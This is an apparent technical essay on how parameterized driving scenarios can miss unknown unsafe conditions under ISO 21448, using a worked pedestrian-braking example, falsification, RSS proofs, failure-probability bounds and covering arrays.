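# Unknown unsafe scenarios and the limits of a chosen scenario parameterization

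## What is a driving scenario, and how is it turned into parameters?

An automated driving system is the set of sensors and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in place of a human driver. Its developers must show that it drives safely before the public rides in it. One way is to drive the vehicle for a very large number of kilometres and record what goes wrong. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, judged this too expensive for vehicles with a high degree of automation. They proposed that developers instead vary the traffic situations deliberately and check the vehicle in each of them. Putze, de Graaff and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes*, describe this scenario-based approach as the state of the art, with a large share of the work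 done in simulators. Regulators also rely on it. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted a regulation that requires manufacturers to demonstrate a sound design through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads (UN News, 2026).

A scenario-based test varies only the parameters its designers chose. If engineers describe a street by the speed of a car and the position of a pedestrian, their tests will cover many speeds and positions on the same dry road, and the vehicle may still fail on a wet one. An unknown unsafe scenario is a situation that causes the vehicle to behave dangerously and that its developers have not identified. ISO 21448, the international standard for dangerous vehicle behaviour that occurs without a malfunction, sets developers the goal of minimising such scenarios. Because the designers may have left out a parameter that matters, it is hard to judge how much a clean test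 result shows about the vehicle's safety.

### Scenes, scenarios and the operational design domain

A scene is a snapshot of the road and its surroundings, everything that moves, the state of each road user, and the relations among them at one instant. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, so it lasts for some time, and it includes what the road users do. Ulbrich and colleagues proposed both definitions in 2015, and ISO 21448 adopted them with slight changes of wording. The original definition of a scene includes the qualification that its description can be complete only in a simulated world, which *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) quotes in its literature review. On a real street, the description is partial and uncertain, and it depends on the observer. A simulated scene can be described completely because it contains only what its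 programmers put there.

The third basic term is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to operate. It can restrict the vehicle to certain roads, weather, times of day or kinds of traffic. One can think of it as a very large collection of scenarios, in all of which the vehicle should drive safely. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a particular highway in Stockholm in sunny weather. The description is easy to understand, but it omits many details a test engineer would need, such as how low the sun is. They therefore distinguish an ODD described in words from one defined by parameters, and they regard the mismatch between the two as a major source of gaps in a system's specification. They also know of no method that defines an ODD completely.

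### From words to ranges to single values

Menzel and colleagues described scenarios at three levels, and most of the later literature follows them.

A functional scenario describes a driving situation in words, such as a car following a truck around a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway. Engineers choose a vocabulary for these descriptions to suit the system. A system that drives on motorways needs terms for weather, but weather may be irrelevant to one that parks cars in a garage. So the engineers decide that some things will not matter before they write down any numbers.

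A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each parameter a range. The lanes become two lane widths, the curve becomes a radius, and the vehicles become two positions along the lane. The engineers can add a probability distribution for each range and conditions that link the parameters. Here the truck's position must be greater than the car's, because the car is following the truck. A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter. Only concrete scenarios can run in a simulator or on a test track, and each becomes a test case once somebody adds pass/fail criteria.

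Menzel and colleagues say they shortened the list of parameters so that the example would fit in the paper. A real truck also has dimensions, a weight and an engine, and a single word from the vocabulary may need many more parameters than they gave it. Zhang and colleagues assume more generally that a logical scenario never fully reflects the functional scenario behind it, because nobody can list all the relevant parameters. Turning words into numbers adds precision but shrinks the set of situations that the tests can reach.

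*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) defines a logical scenario as a function that maps each point in a finite-dimensional parameter space to one concrete scenario, given fixed models of how the road users move. This definition has the same limit, because the designer has to write every degree of freedom into the space by hand. In an abstract scenario, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems — Vocabulary* (2022) places between the functional and the logical level, the designer states constraints and leaves everything else free. In an example from Neurohr and colleagues, three cars overtake a slow tractor on a country road while two cars come the other way. The order in which the three overtake, their order afterwards and the moments at which the oncoming cars pass combine to at least 360 different courses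 of events (6 × 6 × 10). A short abstract scenario covers them all, while a logical scenario would have to encode them in its parameters.

This helps more against forgetting a manoeuvre than against forgetting a property of the world. An abstract scenario leaves free only the variables in its underlying model of the world, which is also written by people.

In practice the chosen parameters tend to describe motion. Putze and colleagues, who measure how varied a set of generated scenarios is, vary only the movements of the road users and keep the road, the roadside, the environmental conditions and the set of road users fixed. That choice is reasonable for their narrow question. But Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, found the same emphasis on moving road users across 159 articles on scenario generation (SOTIF, "safety of the intended functionality",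 is the subject of ISO 21448).

### Searching for a failure

Falsification is an automated search for a concrete scenario in which the system breaks a stated safety requirement. It takes a system, a simulator that supplies the road and the other road users, a requirement precise enough for a computer to check, and a search algorithm. The algorithm picks a value for each parameter, the simulator runs the scenario, and a monitoring program scores the run by its safety margin, which is positive if the system met the requirement and negative if it did not. The algorithm uses the scores so far to choose the next values, moving towards smaller margins. The search ends when it finds a counterexample, a run with a negative margin that the engineers can replay and study, or when it reaches its limit on time or simulation runs. If it finds no counterexample, confidence in the system grows with the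 number of runs, but proving that no failure exists could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of them, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a standard benchmark as its running example. A simulated car with an automatic gearbox must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search chooses ten numbers, seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds, so the margin (120 minus the peak speed) is about 0.4 and the car narrowly meets the requirement. With full throttle throughout, the speed reaches 120.2 and the margin is about −0.2, so this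 run is a counterexample. The car starts from rest in every run, and throttle and brake are its only inputs. A downhill road would carry a car past 120 sooner, but the search cannot test one because none of the ten numbers changes the slope of the road.

Corso and colleagues state this restriction in their definition of the problem. They hold the system and its environment fixed, so the outcome depends only on the quantities the search can vary.

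### A pedestrian steps into the road

Birkemeyer and colleagues explain logical scenarios with a car that drives through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. In a slightly fuller version of this example, a car approaches a pedestrian who steps into the road, and the car starts to brake 0.5 seconds after the pedestrian appears. The step-out distance is the distance between the car and the pedestrian when the pedestrian steps out.

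| Quantity | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Car speed | 20–50 km/h | 50 km/h |
| Pedestrian speed | 2–6 km/h | 4 km/h |
| Step-out distance | 25–60 m | 30 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.5 s in every run | 0.5 s |

The requirement is that the car does not touch the pedestrian, and the smallest gap between them during the run can serve as the margin. At 50 km/h the car covers about 7 metres before the brakes act, so in the table's concrete scenario it has 23 metres left to stop.

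This description omits, among other things, road friction, standing water, the slope, glare from a low sun, dirt on the camera lens and street lighting. It also leaves out a parked van that hides the pedestrian until the last moment, a bicycle the pedestrian is pushing, a second pedestrian behind the first, dark clothing, worn tyres and a heavy load in the boot.

A simulator still needs a value for every factor it models, including those the scenario leaves out. For example, it needs the grip between tyre and road to calculate how quickly the car slows down. If the scenario doesn't specify the grip, the simulator uses a default set by its programmers, typically the value for dry asphalt. The other factors have defaults too. By default there is no second pedestrian, and the scenario file doesn't record that the street is otherwise empty. The simulator may not model some factors at all. If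 its tyre model has no variable for wear, every tyre behaves as if it were new, and a tester can't change this without rewriting the model.

A simulator's motion models also contain defaults. In a simple simulator, the pedestrian walks in a straight line at a steady speed, but real people hesitate, turn back or break into a run. The half-second delay is also a default. On a real street, the delay depends on how soon the car's software recognises a person, and glare or a bicycle the person is pushing might well lengthen it.

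Recordings of real traffic also lose any detail that the parameters leave out. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how analysts extract concrete scenarios from recorded drives and assign each one to a logical scenario if its parameter values correspond. Under the three parameters above, a crossing in a downpour and one on a dry morning would count as the same concrete scenario if the two speeds and the distance were the same.

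### Three ways to miss a scenario

Suppose the testers vary the car's speed in whole kilometres per hour, the pedestrian's speed in half kilometres per hour and the distance in whole metres, which gives 31 × 9 × 36 = 10,044 concrete scenarios. If the braking software has a defect that appears only at car speeds between 33.2 and 33.8 km/h, the tests at 33 and 34 km/h pass and the testers miss the failure, even though it lies within the range they are exploring.

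Testers can also miss a combination of parameter values. Ten thousand runs take a long time if each lasts minutes, so they might vary one parameter at a time and hold the other two at a middle value, which needs only 74 runs. Those runs include a car at 50 km/h and a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead, but never both together, even though that combination leaves the car the least room to stop.

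In the remaining case, the car fails because there is water on the road. Water is not a parameter, so the testers could run all 10,044 scenarios, or ten million on a finer grid, without finding the failure. More runs or a cleverer search can in principle uncover an untried value or an untried combination of values. To uncover an omitted factor, somebody has to change the parameterization, which is the set of parameters and their ranges, and must first have a reason to suspect that something is missing. Zhang and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they trace an unknown critical scenario either to an unknown combination of known factors or to an unknown factor.

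Testers cannot solve this problem by making everything a parameter. If each of the twelve factors above had only two settings, such as wet or dry, there would be 4,096 versions of the street, and the full grid would grow from about 10,000 runs to about 41 million. So they leave factors out, often rightly, because many properties of a street make no difference to whether the car stops. But if every run holds a factor at its default, testers cannot tell from the results whether leaving it out is harmless or dangerous.

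## What does ISO 21448 mean by an unknown unsafe scenario?

A car can hit a pedestrian because the street is wet, even though its brakes work, its camera delivers clear pictures and its software runs as its programmers intended. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, assumes that the intended function is safe and covers faults that make the vehicle depart from it. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers the danger that remains when there is no fault.

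According to ISO, this danger typically arises when the vehicle perceives its surroundings wrongly, copes badly with variations in sensor signals or the environment, or makes decisions that surprise the people around it. These causes matter most for functions that use machine learning. ISO aims for the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that society would judge unacceptable in the context. Some danger may therefore remain, and developers have to argue that it is small enough.

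ISO acknowledges that one could call such a weakness a systematic fault, which would bring it under ISO 26262, but maintains that such weaknesses need different countermeasures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that developers then have to keep two sets of activities and documents consistent.

### From an insufficiency to harm

ISO (2022) describes a chain of causes that starts with a functional insufficiency in the vehicle. The insufficiency can be in the specification, such as a rule for following distance that leaves out some cases, or in performance, such as a sensor with too short a range. It causes no harm until a specific condition of the scenario, called a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy,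 and the triggering condition is the circumstance that leads it to misread the sign.

The braking is hazardous behaviour, but it causes harm only in a situation where it can injure someone, such as when a car is close behind. Someone must also fail to control that situation, for instance because the driver behind reacts too late.

In the pedestrian example at 50 km/h, the car has 23 of its 30 metres left once the brakes act. The braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the grip between tyre and road. With a grip of 0.8, a plausible value for dry asphalt, the car needs about 12 metres. If water reduces the grip to 0.4, the car needs nearly 25 metres and reaches the pedestrian at about 12 km/h. The insufficiency is the lack of a rule in the specification for slowing down on a wet road, and the water is the triggering condition. The hazardous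 behaviour is approaching too fast to stop in time. Harm follows if the pedestrian is still in the way.

A weakness that is tolerable on its own can become dangerous when combined with another. Suppose the grip is 0.5, and glare lengthens the delay before braking from half a second to a full second. The car stops after about 27 metres with the poorer grip alone, and after about 26 metres with the longer delay alone. With both, it needs about 34 metres, so it hits the pedestrian. ISO calls a weakness a multiple-point functional insufficiency if it leads to hazardous behaviour only together with weaknesses in other elements. In this example, the weaknesses are a camera that is slow in glare and a planner that ignores grip.

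ISO adds that an insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's lifecycle.

### Four areas and the movement between them

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the preliminary specification that preceded the standard, sorts scenarios into four numbered areas and gives a goal for three of them.

| Area | Scenarios | What developers should do |
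|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, safe | Keep this area as large as possible |
| 2 | Known, unsafe | Improve the function or restrict its use, so that the scenario moves to Area 1 |
| 3 | Unknown, unsafe | Search with an acceptable level of effort and move every find to Area 2 |
| 4 | Unknown, safe | Nothing; the area is there for completeness |

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) uses the later wording for the areas, with "hazardous" and "not hazardous" in place of "unsafe" and "safe".

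The wet street starts in Area 3. If an engineer thinks of it, or a test vehicle slides on a rainy day, the scenario moves to Area 2. The developers can then make the car drive more slowly in the rain, which moves the scenario to Area 1, or they can exclude wet roads from the operational design domain. If they exclude them, the car also has to recognise a wet road and respond safely. The move from Area 3 to Area 2 changes only what the developers know, so the car remains just as dangerous on a wet street until they act.

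The 2019 specification gives the example of a radar-based emergency brake. Manhole covers, tunnels and drinks cans can return an echo that resembles an obstacle, and sudden braking could cause a rear-end collision. The developers limit the strength or duration of the braking, then test the known cases on a track, in simulation or on long drives. They eliminate all of them except a moving drinks can, which they accept because they assume it rarely appears in front of a car. A known unsafe scenario can therefore stay in Area 2 if its risk is low enough. For Area 3, they drive a route representative of the target market to gather statistical evidence about the scenarios they have not found.

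### The clauses and their history

Clause 7 of the standard covers the search for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. The 2019 text recommends that engineers work in both directions, from a component's known limits to the scenarios that would expose them, and from environmental conditions and foreseeable misuse to the limits these would reveal. It lists categories such as weather, glare and interference from other vehicles, and gives examples such as a heavy woollen coat that affects ultrasonic sensors. It also tells engineers to draw on similar projects and field experience, so what they find depends partly on what they and their colleagues have already encountered.

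Clause 10 covers the evaluation of known scenarios and Clause 11 that of unknown ones. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises Clause 11 as requiring the results to demonstrate that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. Clause 13 requires a process for monitoring vehicles in operation.

In the 2022 edition, ISO added Clause 13 and extended the scope to cover levels 1 to 5, where level 5 has no restriction on where the system may drive. ISO had written the 2019 text mainly for emergency systems and for driver assistance at levels 1 and 2, where a human still supervises. According to that text, higher levels might need additional measures. The 2022 edition also replaced "triggering event" with "triggering condition", which better fits a state such as a wet road that can last for hours.

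The titles of Clauses 10 and 11 also changed. In ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft circulated for comment, they were "Evaluation of known hazardous scenarios (Area 2)" and "Evaluation of unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3)". The published titles drop the area numbers and the word "hazardous". They fit the work better, since a team doesn't know whether a scenario is hazardous before evaluating it.

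ISO marked the 2022 edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* for revision on 14 October 2025, and the study of a working draft for the second edition started on 3 July 2026. The new project's scope statement repeats the 2022 one, so it doesn't show whether the committee will change the four areas. The concept is also spreading beyond road vehicles, and ISO's *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality* is at the committee draft stage.

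### What counts as evidence on unknown scenarios

Developers first set an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. They then set a validation target that would show they have met it, such as no hazardous behaviour during a test drive of Y hours. ISO does not specify X or Y. One rationale in the 2019 text is the French principle GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), under which a new system's residual risk should not be significantly higher than that of comparable existing systems. For level 3 and above, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* finds the standard vague on how to break a whole-vehicle criterion down into verifiable performance for each component.

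To evaluate the residual risk, the 2022 edition suggests 16 methods, according to Birkemeyer and colleagues. The 2019 specification listed 12, among them:

- tests with added noise or randomised inputs
- simulation of selected scenarios
- tests of rare conditions and foreseeable misuse
- comparison with existing systems
- long drives and trials with a fleet

Developers choose from the list and justify the length of each test. Under the 2019 specification, only each clause's objectives were binding, and a company could claim compliance by listing them and arguing that it had met them.

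These methods differ in how well they can reveal an omitted factor. The selected test cases come from technical analysis and "error guessing", so they start from what engineers already suspect. Randomised inputs range more widely, but only over the disturbances somebody has programmed, such as flipped camera images or false radar targets. Long drives and fleet trials can expose the system to conditions such as wet roads even if nobody has made water a parameter, but engineers still choose the routes. In the 2019 example of a lane-keeping system, the long drive followed a "knowledge-based driving catalogue". It revealed no further unknown unsafe scenario, and the developers accepted the residual risk. If the catalogue left out a condition, the drive could have included it only by chance.

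Birkemeyer and colleagues object that ISO 21448 provides no metric for the number of hazardous scenarios and their probability of occurrence. It also does not specify a technique for generating scenarios or a measure of whether a set of them is good enough. Manufacturers therefore cannot tell when the residual risk is low enough for release, and legislators cannot tell which sets of tests should qualify a vehicle for public roads.

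ASAM's *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, an assessment by an industry body for testing standards, also criticized a draft that preceded the 2022 edition for giving no details on how to combine simulation with track tests and real driving. The 2021 draft does have a section on scenario parameterization and sampling, but it is in an informative annex, which contains guidance and no requirements.

### Known to whom, and unsafe for which car?

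The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 defines 34 terms in its vocabulary, but "unknown scenario" is not among them, and other writers use the phrase in different ways. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues, 2020) applies it to scenarios against which the vehicle has not been tested. On that reading, a car speed of 33.4 km/h is unknown if the testers tried only whole numbers. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a program that turns descriptions of triggering conditions, such as clutter or a narrow passage, into simulated layouts. The program flags a layout as unknown and unsafe when the navigation system violates a safety boundary, even though the triggering condition was already known and only the arrangement is new. By this count, a company could move thousands of scenarios out of Area 3 without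 varying any factor it had left out of its parameterization.

Different people also know different things. A tyre engineer knows how water affects braking distance, and a camera supplier may know how its product behaves in low sun, but the team that writes the test scenarios may know neither. The 2019 specification calls for manufacturers and suppliers to cooperate to discover such limitations. A test campaign depends on how much of this knowledge reaches the people who choose its parameters.

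Birkemeyer and colleagues point out that whether a scenario is unsafe depends on the interaction between the scenario and the system under test. A car that slows down in the rain can pass the wet-street test while another fails it. A software update can fix one failure and introduce another, so a scenario can leave Area 1 even if the road has not changed. The 2019 text partly addresses this by requiring developers to repeat, for every release, tests that have uncovered a triggering event leading to potentially hazardous behaviour. Developers may narrow the scope of these tests if they can justify it. The repeated tests will not detect an untested scenario that an update has made unsafe.

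The 2019 specification invites readers to imagine the size of each of the four areas as the proportion of scenarios in it. That proportion depends on how the testers list the scenarios, even when the car and the street stay the same. In the pedestrian example, the grid has 10,044 concrete scenarios. On a dry street, with a grip of 0.8, the car stops in time in all of them. On a wet street, with a grip of 0.4, it fails to stop in time in 252, or 2.5%. If the testers list the wet and dry streets together, the share of failures falls to 1.25%. If they distinguish nine kinds of dry weather and only one kind of wet, it falls to 0.25%.

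Weighting each scenario by how often it occurs would remove this dependence on the list, but nobody knows how often an unidentified condition occurs. Marko and colleagues trace the difficulty to the operational design domain. Engineers have to divide the world into relevant and irrelevant parts to obtain a finite specification, and any such division is wrong because "literally anything physically possible can happen in reality". They note that even on a motorway, designers might overlook extreme weather or a cyclist who is not allowed to be there.

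In the standard's defense, the areas were never meant as a measurement. The 2019 text calls them a "mental model" for structuring the document, and they work well for that purpose. Under this model, a team fixes the failures it has found and keeps looking for others, treating these as separate tasks that need different evidence. It can do this without knowing how large any area is.

The reply is weaker for release decisions. Under the same specification, developers must argue that Area 3 is "sufficiently small" and that the probability of encountering its scenarios is low enough. These are quantitative claims, and the diagram does not support them. The evidence has to come from the tests and drives, and its value depends on whether they exposed the car to the factors its developers left out.

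## What does a failure-free search say about factors it left out?

Suppose a test campaign's only flaw is that its designers left out some factors. The search finds every failure within its space, the simulator reproduces the physics exactly, and the safety requirement is correct. These assumptions are generous. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compared four falsification algorithms on control systems with AI components, and each algorithm failed to break at least one system that another could break. But the assumptions isolate the effect of omission, so any doubt that remains under them will also remain after engineers improve the search, the simulator and the requirement.

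### Safe at the default and safe everywhere

Let θ stand for the parameters of the campaign. In the pedestrian example these are the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the step-out distance. Let z stand for all the omitted factors together, such as grip, glare and tyre wear, and let z₀ stand for their default values. A perfect campaign that finds no failure supports this statement:

*The car is safe for every θ at z = z₀.*

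The developers want to claim something larger:

*The car is safe for every θ and every z in its operational design domain.*

The larger claim implies the smaller one, because z₀ is one of the values that z can take. The smaller claim can be true when the larger one is false, for example if a car stops in time on dry asphalt but slides into the pedestrian on a wet street.

Better analysis of the results cannot show how a car behaves under a factor the search left out. Suppose two cars run the same software, except that one has an extra rule that slows it down on wet roads. All 10,044 runs of the grid take place on a dry road, where the rule never acts, so both cars produce identical results. Only the car with the rule is safe in the rain, but an analyst could not identify it from those results.

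### The same street with less grip

A car that starts to brake after half a second stops within the distance

d = 0.5v + v²/(2μg),

where the first term is the distance it covers before the brakes act and the second is the braking distance at a grip of μ. The hardest scenario in the space is a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a pedestrian who steps out 25 metres ahead. With the default grip of 0.8, the car stops after 19.2 metres, which leaves 5.8 metres to spare. Every other scenario is at least as easy, so every test passes.

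| Grip μ | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Pedestrian 25 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19.2 m | Car stops 5.8 m short |
| 0.6 | 23.3 m | Car stops 1.7 m short |
| 0.4 | 31.5 m | Car arrives at about 26 km/h |
| 0.3 | 39.7 m | Car arrives at about 34 km/h |
| 0.2 | 56.1 m | Car arrives at about 40 km/h |

Setting d to 25 metres and solving for μ gives a threshold of about 0.54. Suppose the grip is below this threshold on 5% of the occasions when a car at 50 km/h meets a pedestrian at 25 metres. The car then fails to stop in time on that 5%, even though the campaign finds no failures. Easier scenarios are also affected. At a grip of 0.3, the car fails in 837 of the 10,044 scenarios, some at speeds as low as 39 km/h.

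*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated car whose assumed grip could differ from the road's real grip. The car calculates its limits on acceleration, steering and following distance from the grip and visibility it assumes. One version kept these fixed at a grip of 0.8 and perfect visibility while the car followed a vehicle that braked hard to a stop. It succeeded in all 18 runs on a dry road in daylight, 17 of 18 on a wet road on a rainy night, and 9 of 18 on snow. It failed on snow because it braked and steered harder than the surface allowed and slid out of its lane. When the car could update only its assumed grip, it completed all 18 runs on snow.

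In the same study, the frozen version also drove the routes with no vehicle ahead. It completed every run on dry and wet roads but only 6 of 18 on snow. Testers who had added a wet road with a grip of 0.4 to their campaign would still have seen every run completed in that scenario. To see the failures, they would have needed to add snow as well. CARLA, the simulator in the study, has no snow surface, so Yang and colleagues laid a snow texture over the road and lowered the tyre grip. All their runs were in simulation, so the percentages do not carry over to real roads, but the mechanism is the same as in the formula.

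### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof covers every value of a parameter, while a test campaign covers only a sample. In the pedestrian example, stopping distance grows with speed, so no car in the space needs more than the 19.2 metres it takes to stop from 50 km/h, and no pedestrian steps out closer than 25 metres. This proves that the car is safe at all speeds between 20 and 50 km/h, including those between the points of a grid. But the proof holds the friction coefficient constant at 0.8, so it shows only that the car is safe on dry asphalt.

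The same limit applies to proofs that engineers use. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules with a mathematical guarantee, and Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye have run it in test vehicles. One rule gives the minimum gap to the car ahead. If that car is stationary and the rear car doesn't accelerate during its reaction time, the rule reduces to the stopping formula above, with the rear car's minimum braking deceleration in place of μg.

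*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines what affects the minimum braking assumed in the proof. A downhill slope weakens braking because the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forwards. In a curve, the tyres use some of their grip for turning. Overheated brakes, a puddle splashed onto a brake disc, worn tread and gravel also reduce braking. The paper mentions a road that suddenly ices over and a lorry that spilled a load of slime eels. If the real braking falls below the assumed value, the proof is still mathematically correct but no longer applies to the car.

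Their review also found a gap in the original proof, which compared the positions of the two cars only after both had stopped. In the equations, a rear car with much better brakes could pass through the front car and still stop behind it. They were able to correct the equation because it already included both cars and their brakes, but adding a term for slime eels would require someone to think of them first.

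### A bound on the probability of failure

Even if developers cannot rule out failure, they might hope to show that it is improbable. Take encounters whose parameters lie within the tested ranges and split their failures into two groups:

P(failure) = P(failure and z = z₀) + P(failure and z ≠ z₀).

A perfect campaign without a failure makes the first term zero. The second term cannot exceed the probability that z differs from its default, so

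P(failure) ≤ P(z ≠ z₀).

The campaign does not support a tighter bound, because its failure-free result is consistent with any failure probability from zero up to the bound. The probability is zero if none of the omitted factors matters, and it equals the bound if the car fails whenever any of them departs from its default.

In practice the bound is often useless. Grip varies continuously and is almost never exactly 0.8, so the bound is 1. An engineer who knows the stopping formula can replace "different from 0.8" with "below 0.54", which gives the 5% in the example. That improvement comes from a formula that includes grip, and more tests at 0.8 would not have provided it. With many factors, the bound is loose even if each has only two settings. If the twelve omitted factors in the pedestrian example were independent and each was at its default 95% of the time, all twelve would be at their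 defaults in only 54% of encounters, and the bound would be 46%. The bound cannot be calculated for a factor nobody has listed, and statistics on unseen categories can help only under their own assumptions.

Programs that estimate failure probabilities have the same problem, though it is harder to see. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) describe a method intended to find all the most relevant failures of an automated vehicle. They simulated a left turn onto a road with other cars. At each time step, another driver can behave normally, slow down or speed up by a medium or large amount, switch the indicator, or change the intention to turn. The researchers gave these seven options probabilities from 0.976 for normal driving down to 0.001, and noted that such numbers should come from real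 driving data. The seven probabilities add up to 1, so anything else a driver might do, and any failure that depends on it, has probability zero in the estimate.

### When leaving a factor out does no harm

In some circumstances testers can justify leaving a factor out, but each justification relies on knowledge that the campaign itself does not supply.

A factor is harmless to leave out if it has no effect on the outcome, whatever the values of the parameters and the other factors. The colour of a parked car does not affect the stopping formula, but it may affect the half-second delay if a camera picks out a pedestrian less easily against a dark background. To claim that a factor has no effect, engineers need to know every way it could affect the car's behaviour, which is hard with learned perception software.

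A quick experiment can make a relevant factor look irrelevant. At 50 km/h with a step-out distance of 40 metres, the car stops in time on both a dry street and a wet one, so water seems not to matter. The results of Yang and colleagues could mislead in a similar way. Their most basic controller, which had no safety limits, completed every wet run with no vehicle ahead. When a vehicle ahead braked hard on a wet road, this time at night in heavy rain, the controller completed only 9 of 18 runs.

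Leaving out a factor is also harmless if its default value is the worst case. If the testers in the pedestrian example had set the grip to 0.3 in every run, they would have found the 837 failures without making grip a parameter. If the car had passed every test at that grip, it would also have been safe at every higher grip, because stopping distance shrinks as grip rises. To use this argument, engineers need to know how low the grip can go and that more grip always helps.

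More grip under the car ahead can make a following car less safe. The following car is worst off when it is on ice and the car ahead brakes on a cleared strip of road. A simulator that applies one value of grip to the whole road cannot reproduce this case, whatever default it uses. Koopman and colleagues add that the coefficient of friction can exceed 1 on some materials, so a rigorous proof cannot cap the front car's braking without restricting the tyres people may fit.

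Designing for the worst case can also make a car unusable. For two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), Koopman and colleagues calculated that the rear car needs a gap of 621 to 727 metres if it can brake at only 0.05 to 0.1 g. At 0.6 to 1.0 g it needs between 2 and 72 metres, depending on the brakes of the car ahead. A gap of more than half a kilometre would be unacceptable on a dry road. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into small regions, such as dry flat roads and icy hills, and proving safety for the worst case within each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has recognised which region it is in. That problem is better defined, but engineers still have to decide which factors separate the regions.

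The third justification is a bounded disturbance, a variation that stands in for factors nobody has named. In the pedestrian example, testers could let the car's deceleration take any value from 5.4 to 7.8 m/s² instead of fixing it at 7.8. The car stops within 25 metres throughout this range. The result then covers wet leaves, worn tyres, a loaded boot and causes no engineer has thought of, as long as they don't reduce deceleration below 5.4 m/s².

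This is the most useful of the justifications for unknown scenarios, because engineers need to know only which quantity the unknown factors affect and by how much. They can be wrong about the quantity. A range of decelerations does not cover glare, which affects the delay, or a second pedestrian, who affects neither deceleration nor delay. They can also be wrong about the amount, because factors that are harmless separately can cause a collision together, as poor grip and glare did in the earlier example. On a level road with a grip of 0.6 the car stops in 23.3 metres, and on a 10% downhill slope with a grip of 0.8 it stops in about 21. On the same slope with a grip of 0.6 it needs nearly 27 metres and hits the pedestrian. A range set by looking at slopes and surfaces separately would therefore be too narrow.

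Widening the range to be safe can also produce a model that allows more behaviour than the real environment contains. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), such a model is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. The paper also says that it may be impossible even to define all the variables that a model of the environment should include.

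### Why testers cannot add every factor

Turning every omitted factor into a parameter is already impractical with the twelve factors omitted from the pedestrian example. A hundred factors with only two settings each have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a million runs per second, testing them all would take about three million times the age of the universe. Developers of testing tools therefore deliberately keep the search space small. The toolkit in *VERIFAI* (2019), for instance, searches over semantic features, which describe the meaning of a scene, rather than the pixels of an image.

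Most failures, however, should not require one particular setting of all 100 factors. If a failure needs only two factors to take certain values, testing every pair of factors in each of its four settings is enough to find it. The 4,950 pairs have 19,800 settings in total. For failures that need three factors, there are 161,700 triples with eight settings each, or 1,293,600 settings. These numbers are manageable, and covering them takes far fewer runs, because each run sets all 100 factors and so covers 4,950 pairwise settings at once.

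A covering array is a table of tests in which every combination of settings for any t factors appears at least once. Testing with such a table is called t-way or combinatorial testing, or pairwise testing when t = 2. For 100 two-valued factors, ten runs are enough to cover all 19,800 pairwise settings. Each factor is switched on in a different set of five runs that includes run 1. There are 126 such sets, so each of the 100 factors can have its own. Any two factors are both on in run 1. Because their sets differ but have the same size, each factor is on in some run where the other is off. Because the sets share run 1, together they cover at most nine runs, which leaves at least one run where both factors are off.

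Larger groups of factors need more runs, but not many more. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, shows a table of 13 tests that covers all three-way settings of ten two-valued factors, where exhaustive testing needs 1,024. The number of tests needed to cover all t-way settings of n factors with v values each grows in proportion to vᵗ log n, so going from 10 factors to 100 only about doubles it.

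In the pedestrian example, the same method could test the twelve omitted factors with eight versions of the street. Each factor is on in four of them, and every combination of settings for any two factors appears at least once. The full grid on these eight versions takes about 80,000 runs, compared with 41 million for all 4,096 versions. These runs would expose any failure that depends on at most two of the twelve factors, at any tested speed and distance, provided that two settings per factor are enough.

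### How many factors does a failure need?

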